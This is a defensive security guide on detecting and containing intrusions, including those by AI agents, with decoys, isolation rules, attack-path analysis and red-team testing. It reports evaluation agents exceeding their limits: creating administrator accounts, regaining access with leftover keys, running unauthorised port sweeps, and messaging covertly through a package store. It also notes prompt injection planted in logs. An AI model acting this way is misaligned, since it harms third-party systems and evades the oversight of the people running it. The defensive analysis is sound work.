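| A burst of denied requests | It tries each credential on many services | A scheduled job with an expired password |
| One account reads many stored secrets | It is looking for its next credential | Software starting many services at once |
| An action repeats after it has succeeded | Copies of the agent duplicate each other's work | A program retrying after a lost reply |

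The May 2026 intrusion through a marimo notebook included several of these. According to Zerohunt, the attacker requested a key from the secrets manager 12 times in 22 seconds, then opened eight parallel connections to the gateway from six different addresses.

What counts as unusual depends on the company. Kaspersky notes that legitimate work rarely causes hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes, and advises basing each alert's threshold on normal error rates. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes an alarm for more than 25 logins from one machine in 10 seconds, which went off within 2.5 seconds in trials. Such short time windows can miss a lot of slower activity. The agents at Hugging Face averaged one action every 11 seconds on their busiest day, so companies also need rules that count events over hours, such as the number of systems an account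 has tried to enter since midnight.

These rules work only if someone can see the records together. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* found that the evidence was often in the logs during an attack, but teams had to assemble it from disconnected sources. The small company should copy logs from its login server, firewalls, servers and cloud accounts to one place where an intruder with an ordinary administrator account can't delete them. Mandiant also advises keeping logs for well over the usual 90 days, because some intruders stay for more than a year.

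### Decoys

A decoy is an account, file or credential that has no legitimate use. The packaging manufacturer could replace the backup password in its old script with the password of a decoy account that has no permissions. No program or employee needs that account, so any login attempt warrants a phone call.

Decoys raise fewer false alarms than scan detectors. Suppose the manufacturer suffers one serious intrusion every five years. If a scan detector raises 20 false alarms a month, staff will investigate 1,200 of them for each real intrusion, compared with ten if somebody touches a decoy by mistake twice a year. Decoy credentials usually raise fewer false alarms than decoy files, because backup and antivirus programs open every file they find.

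Decoys should work well against an intruder that is thorough and loses little when an attempt fails. An agent that reads all 40,000 documents on a file server will read the one containing the false password, and it may try the password before considering why it was there. A more cautious agent might recognise the trap or reach its target without encountering it.

There is little evidence on which of these happens more often. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, but its report gives no results from them. The company should therefore treat decoys as a cheap addition to its other alerts, and keep those alerts just as sensitive when a decoy lies on the same path.

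### Telling an intruder from a backup job

Legitimate automation looks a lot like an automated insider. The small company's backup account logs in to every server at night, its vulnerability scanner connects to everything, and a programmer's AI assistant may read files that contain keys. In its August threat hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) found that AI agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate people did. A lead is only a reason to look more closely, and ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters handle more than 14 million a day but send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 142,000 leads.

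Ignoring only the expected activity of a known program is safer than ignoring all its alerts, which would hide an intruder who has taken it over. For example, the company can set its software not to flag logins from the backup server to the other servers between 01:00 and 03:00, but still to raise an alert if the backup account logs in from a laptop or starts reading payroll records.

Elastic recommends a similar division. Defenders can suppress routine events based on a machine's role, such as repeated software installations on a machine that builds programs. They should keep alerts for stolen credentials and unusual connections, even when an approved AI agent triggers them. The June port sweep at OpenAI came from an approved test, so a blanket exception would have covered it.

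### Automatic isolation

Software can isolate a machine in seconds, which may be the only way to stop a 29-minute breakout at two in the morning. But if a false alarm disconnects the login server at 09:00, sixty people can't work, and an intruder who understands the isolation rule could trigger it on purpose.

The company can decide in advance which actions are cheap enough to automate.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Who decides |
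|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | One person stops work | Software |
| End an account's sessions | One person logs in again | Software |
| Switch off the email agent | Customers wait for replies | Software |
| Disable the backup account | Backups stop until somebody restores it | The administrator on call |
| Isolate the login server | Everyone stops work | The administrator, under a plan that management has approved |

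Wrongly isolating a laptop at 02:00 causes almost no disruption because its owner is asleep, and that is also when people are slowest to respond to an alert. The software can therefore act on weaker evidence at night than in the morning. For uncertain alerts, Kaspersky suggests a temporary block or a limit on the number of requests to give a person time to investigate.

Isolating a machine doesn't cancel the credentials copied from it. In the May intrusion, a company that took an hour to respond would have disconnected the machine running the notebook just before the attacker first used the stolen cloud credentials. The attacker could still have used the copies to take the database.

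Unit 42 therefore recommends revoking credentials, ending sessions, freezing the systems that release software, and isolating cloud accounts all at the same time. In the ten-hour attack, the agents had set up several separate ways back in, and closing one would have left the others open. OpenAI faced a similar job on 20 July, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created and disabled 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages. The previous day, agents had regained administrator access to the store with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

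AI can help decide which machines to isolate, but it isn't yet reliable enough to make the most disruptive decisions alone. Vallabhaneni and colleagues argue that language models shouldn't choose which machine to isolate, because a full description of a large network doesn't fit into a model's input and a model that lacks information may guess. In their system, a separately trained program chooses what to investigate, a language model explains the findings, and a person approves any change to the network.

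Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that, on recorded attacks the system had not seen in training, 91% of its alarms were correct and it caught 87% of the malicious events. The share of false alarms, about one in eleven here, could be much higher on a network where attacks are rarer. The median time from detection to human approval was 6.3 seconds. Nobody can weigh the evidence for disconnecting a server that quickly, so the figure is better read as a measure of the software's speed.

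### Analysing the logs with AI

Once the company has cut off the intruder, it needs to know what they touched to decide which credentials to replace. Agents make this harder by leaving thousands of actions to sort through. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from distractions. It estimates that this took hours instead of days.

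Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking such a model before an incident. This is easier for Hugging Face than for a company with sixty employees, because it hosts open-weight models and already has the hardware and staff to run them. A smaller company could instead ask its AI provider beforehand about access for security work, or hire an incident response firm that has its own model ready. Either way, it should test the arrangement on old attack logs, because a refusal during an intrusion delays the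 response.

The model that reads the logs also needs narrow permissions, because the intruder may have planted instructions in them. If the model can only read the logs and write a report, those instructions can mislead it about what happened, but they can't make it re-enable a disabled account.

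## Testing the defences and choosing what to fix first

Few companies can fix every password, permission, network rule and alert at once. To decide what to fix first, a company can list the attack paths that lead to something valuable and work out which controls would block them. It then needs to test whether those controls work.

### Four routes to one database

A hypothetical furniture retailer keeps its customers' addresses and orders in one database. An intruder who controls a sales laptop has four routes to it:

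- A: through the file server. All staff use this server, and it fetches sales totals from the database every night. An old script on it contains an administrator password that works on both the file server and the database.
- B: through the build server, which assembles new versions of the website. It runs jobs from any machine in the office, and its account can read customer records that it doesn't need.
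- C: directly. The database accepts connections from every laptop and still has an account with the manufacturer's default password.
- D: through the backup server. It has an unpatched flaw, and somebody left a copy of the same administrator password on it. The backups themselves are encrypted.

The retailer is considering three controls. Identity fixes would give each system its own administrator password, remove the saved copies and replace the default password. Trimming permissions would end the build account's access to customer records. Segmentation would stop sales laptops from connecting to the build server, the backup server and the database, and would let the file server connect only to the database.

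| Route | Identity fixes | Trimming the build account | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: file server | Cut | Open | Open |
| B: build server | Open | Cut | Cut |
| C: direct connection | Cut | Open | Cut |
| D: backup server | Cut | Open | Cut |

No single control cuts all four routes. Identity fixes and segmentation cut three each. Segmentation can't cut the route through the file server, because staff need to connect to that server and it needs to connect to the database. Trimming and segmentation together would still leave that route open. Identity fixes combined with either of the other controls would cut all four.

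The retailer needs the identity fixes whatever else it does, and can choose the other control by how much work it takes. If the identity fixes take 20 hours, trimming 4 and segmentation 80, then identity fixes and trimming cut all four routes in 24 hours of work, while identity fixes and segmentation take 100 hours to do the same.

Another network would give another order. If nobody had saved the password on the file server, segmentation alone would cut the three remaining routes.

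Credentials also determined how far the attackers got in a real test. CISA's red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, broke into a US federal organisation (CISA, 2024). The team took over one part of the network completely but couldn't move from there into the Windows systems because it had no credentials for them. It got into those systems separately, through phishing, and found unsecured administrator credentials that gave it control of the whole Windows domain. It then used the organisation's trusted connections to enter a partner's network.

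### Attack graphs and minimum cuts

Researchers call a map of attack paths an attack graph. A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no route from the foothold to the target, and a minimum cut is the smallest such set. The idea comes from 1950s research on how much traffic a railway network could carry. Computers can find a minimum cut quickly, even in a very large graph.

The retailer's four routes share no arrows, so the minimum cut contains four arrows, one from each route. But the retailer pays for controls, and a single control can remove several arrows. The retailer can cut all four routes with two controls, but not with fewer.

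To find the controls that block every route in the fewest hours of work, the retailer can take each combination, erase the arrows it would remove from the graph, and check whether any route is left. Three controls give eight combinations and fifteen give 32,768, which a computer can still check in seconds. A large organisation may have hundreds of possible controls, which give far too many combinations to check. It can still find a good plan, though not always the best one, by choosing the control that cuts the most remaining routes per hour of work, redrawing the graph and repeating. Using this method, the retailer would choose trimming and then the identity fixes, which is the 24-hour plan.

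Heat-ray, the Microsoft researchers' software for breaking up identity snowballs, tackled a similar problem on a much larger map.

An attack graph contains only known weaknesses. If the database has an unknown flaw, the intruder may have a route that isn't on the graph, so the retailer also needs somebody to try to reach the database.

### Testing from an assumed foothold

A test can start inside the network, so that the testers spend no time getting past the firewall:

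1. The company chooses a foothold, such as a sales laptop with a salesperson logged in, and gives the tester control of it.
2. It writes down rules that must always hold, which security engineers call invariants. The retailer might write "nobody can read the customer database directly from a sales laptop" and "only the two administrators can delete a backup".
3. An authorised person or AI agent tries to break each rule, within strict limits on systems, hours and methods.
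4. The company fixes whatever the tester found, and the tester tries the same route again, along with close variations.
5. The company repeats the test after changes to its accounts, roles, servers or network rules.

Each rule needs to be specific enough that a test can give a yes-or-no answer, and "the database is secure" is too vague for that. The retailer can also add an invented customer to the database and ask the tester to retrieve that record as proof, so the test doesn't expose a real customer's address.

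A short script can check some of the rules every night without any AI. For example, it can try to connect from a sales laptop to the database and raise an alert if the connection succeeds. But a script tries only the routes its author thought of. OpenAI recommends that organisations also have their own AI agents continuously try to break their most important rules, because a single misconfiguration in an otherwise well-configured network may be enough for an attacker's agents. OpenAI sells models that could do this work, but the argument holds whichever models a company uses.

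### The risks of a test agent

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

An agent may be more likely to exceed its limits when the defences are good. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the discussions.

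If a company's rules work, an agent told to break them has an impossible task too. The company should therefore tell the agent that "no route found" is an acceptable result, and cap the time and tokens it can use.

The agent's standing instructions also matter. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its agents with the software and instructions of its commercial programming tool could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is a good reason to use a finished product instead of a bare model, but it doesn't justify relaxing the network rules around the agent, because one escape can be enough to harm another organisation.

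The tester may find connections to partners, as CISA's red team did. These are out of bounds unless the partner has agreed to the test. After the test, the company should cancel the tester's credentials, undo any changes and restrict access to the findings.

A test can also hide unauthorised activity, as the test behind the June port sweep at OpenAI did. Staff should treat each alert as real until they match it to an entry in the tester's log.

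### Replaying a recorded intrusion

A test from an assumed foothold produces logs that the company can use to check its alarms. In a replay test, the company feeds these logs into its detection software with their original order and timing, and notes which action first triggers an alarm. This doesn't attack any system, because the company replays only the logs.

Suppose a recorded intrusion contains 600 actions over ten hours. The intruder reaches another machine at action 90, after an hour and a half, and the customer database at action 540, after nine hours. The company needs one hour to isolate an intruder.

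| Alarm first fires | Time since the foothold | Intruder isolated | Database saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 40 | 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | Yes |
| Action 310 | 5 hours 10 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes | Yes |
| Action 520 | 8 hours 40 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | No |

The software detected the intrusion in all three cases, but even the alarm at action 40 would have come ten minutes too late to protect the other machine. A count of detected intrusions would not show this failure.

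The company can add or change a detection rule, then replay the recording to see whether the alarm fires earlier. It should also replay recordings of a few ordinary weeks to count false alarms, because a rule that catches the intruder at action 20 is impractical if it also pages the administrator 40 times a night.

In its exercise at the federal organisation, CISA's red team left the system logs intact so that the defenders could trace the whole break-in. The defenders noticed nothing in the first phase. After meeting its initial objectives, the team switched to a wider range of methods, often less sophisticated ones, to get their attention. It later met the staff regularly and proposed new detections based on an intruder's behaviour instead of on particular tools. Such detections are also better suited to catching AI agents, which can build tools nobody has seen before.

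OpenAI ran a similar test on recorded agent runs from the Hugging Face intrusion. It gave them to a model that reviews risky actions in its commercial programming tool and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The result is encouraging but preliminary. A reviewer that flagged every action would catch all the dangerous ones, so the number of harmless actions a reviewer flags matters just as much.

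Replays are also limited because a recorded intruder can't react. A real agent that lost its connection at action 310 might look for another way in. Rules adjusted to fit one recording may miss the next intrusion, so the company should write its rules using some recordings and test them on others.

### What a clean result leaves open

If the tester breaks none of the rules, the company has learned that this tester failed from this foothold on this version of the network. Further failed attempts strengthen the evidence that the rules hold, but perhaps by less than people expect. An agent with a 14% chance of success per attempt would still fail twenty independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

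The company can check the tester's skill by planting a weakness in a copy of the network. If the tester misses it, a clean result on the real network is little evidence that the network is secure. If the tester finds it, that is only modest evidence of skill, because the people who planted it may have made it easier to find than a real weakness.

A stronger tester can also break into a network that withstood earlier tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network that had been through threat modelling and a security design review. After that review and GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts, the network might have seemed secure, but two newer models broke in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported. A company should therefore repeat its tests when a much stronger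 model appears, even if its network hasn't changed.

### The case for the perimeter

A test that starts behind the firewall reveals nothing about how easily an intruder could get there. The NCSC gave priority to that problem in its December 2026 post about Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists the agency's three priorities in order:

1. Remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it. For the rest, know what is exposed, maintain it fast enough, detect suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and recover it.
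2. Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an intruder may already be in them.
3. Strengthen everything else, with passkeys where possible, tested backups, practice in responding to incidents, and the removal of unsupported software.

The NCSC wants organisations to patch exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)". Its *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells them to expect a wave of patches for decades of neglected faults, so meeting that deadline will be hard work. Martin reported that software makers were already issuing patches at record rates by September 2026.

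Zero Energy is weak evidence for putting the perimeter first, because its agents in effect started inside. Two real intrusions, the attack on the marimo notebook and the ten-hour ransomware attack, are better evidence because both began at a service open to the internet. Anyone can attack such a service, whereas an attacker needs a foothold in the network to reach a printer behind the firewall.

Some invented figures show how the perimeter and internal controls work together. Suppose a company expects 0.20 footholds a year: 0.10 through exposed services, 0.08 through phishing and 0.02 through a hijacked AI agent. If half of these lead to the customer database, the company expects 0.10 serious breaches a year, or one every ten years.

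- If it closes or secures every exposed service, it expects 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 breaches a year.
- If it instead halves an intruder's chance of getting from a foothold to the database, it expects 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.
- If it does both, it expects 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or one every forty years.

With these figures the two approaches are equally good, so the company should start with whichever takes less effort. That will often be the perimeter, because switching off an unused service takes minutes. But switching off services does nothing about phishing or the hijacked agent, while internal controls limit the damage from every kind of foothold.

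Moving a service behind a VPN, as the NCSC suggests for many systems, leaves fewer services that strangers can attack, but the VPN remains exposed and needs the same fast patching.

OpenAI focuses more on what happens after one control fails. It advises organisations to protect each security objective with several overlapping, independent controls to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. It also warns that agents may attack the systems that manage those controls.

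The furniture retailer's 24-hour plan falls short of this advice because only one control blocks each route. If an administrator later saves a new shared password on the file server, the route through that server will reopen. Segmentation would add a second barrier to the other three routes, but the file server route would still have only one. To fix this, the retailer could have the database send its sales totals to the file server, then block the file server from opening any connection to the database.

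A company can follow both the NCSC's order of priorities and OpenAI's advice by closing its exposed services this week and adding overlapping controls over the following months, starting with the routes to its most valuable systems. A small company can't afford several barriers everywhere, and the NCSC's assessment of the danger doesn't require them. KBY Technologies reports that the agency warned against treating Zero Energy as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into the networks of some British companies, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

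NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) still recommends the security fundamentals as the best defence against cheap, widely available attacks. Martin's November summary of the agency's view was that AI has mainly reduced the margin for error for organisations that neglect them.

### The first month

A small company can make most of its urgent changes in a month, while a large one needs much of that time just to find out who is responsible for what.

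| Week | Company with sixty employees | Company with thousands of employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan its own addresses from the internet, close unused services, turn on automatic updates, restore one backup as a test, and decide who answers urgent alerts at night | Name an owner for every exposed system, disconnect those that nobody can patch or monitor, and check that urgent alerts reach someone at any hour |
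| 2 | Replace default and shared passwords, give administrators and remote users passkeys, and stop the backup account from logging in to every server | Map the attack paths to its five most valuable systems and find the accounts that many of those paths share |
| 3 | Remove the email agent's unnecessary tools and connections, and limit the backup server's login page to the administrator's workstation | Restrict where those accounts can log in, replace credentials saved on shared systems, and start recording connections for segmentation |
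| 4 | Have a tester start from one laptop, fix the worst route and test it again | Test from a foothold in one department, replay the recording, and rank the remaining controls by the paths they cut |

Exposed services come first in both plans because strangers can already attack them. KBY Technologies suggests listing each one with its owner and marking those the company can't patch within a day. Identities come early because a company can replace a shared password without weeks of traffic records. The small company can also limit its email agent quickly, since it knows the agent's job.

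Software makers, not their customers, should do some of this work. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* urges them to eliminate default passwords and require multi-factor login for privileged users. Until more of them do, a company can require both in any new products it buys.

In week 2, the large company should map the routes to five valuable systems rather than its entire network, because a full map would be out of date before anyone finished it. Five are enough to find the login servers, backup servers and administrator accounts that many routes share. Neither company will finish segmentation in the first month, because just recording the connections takes that long.
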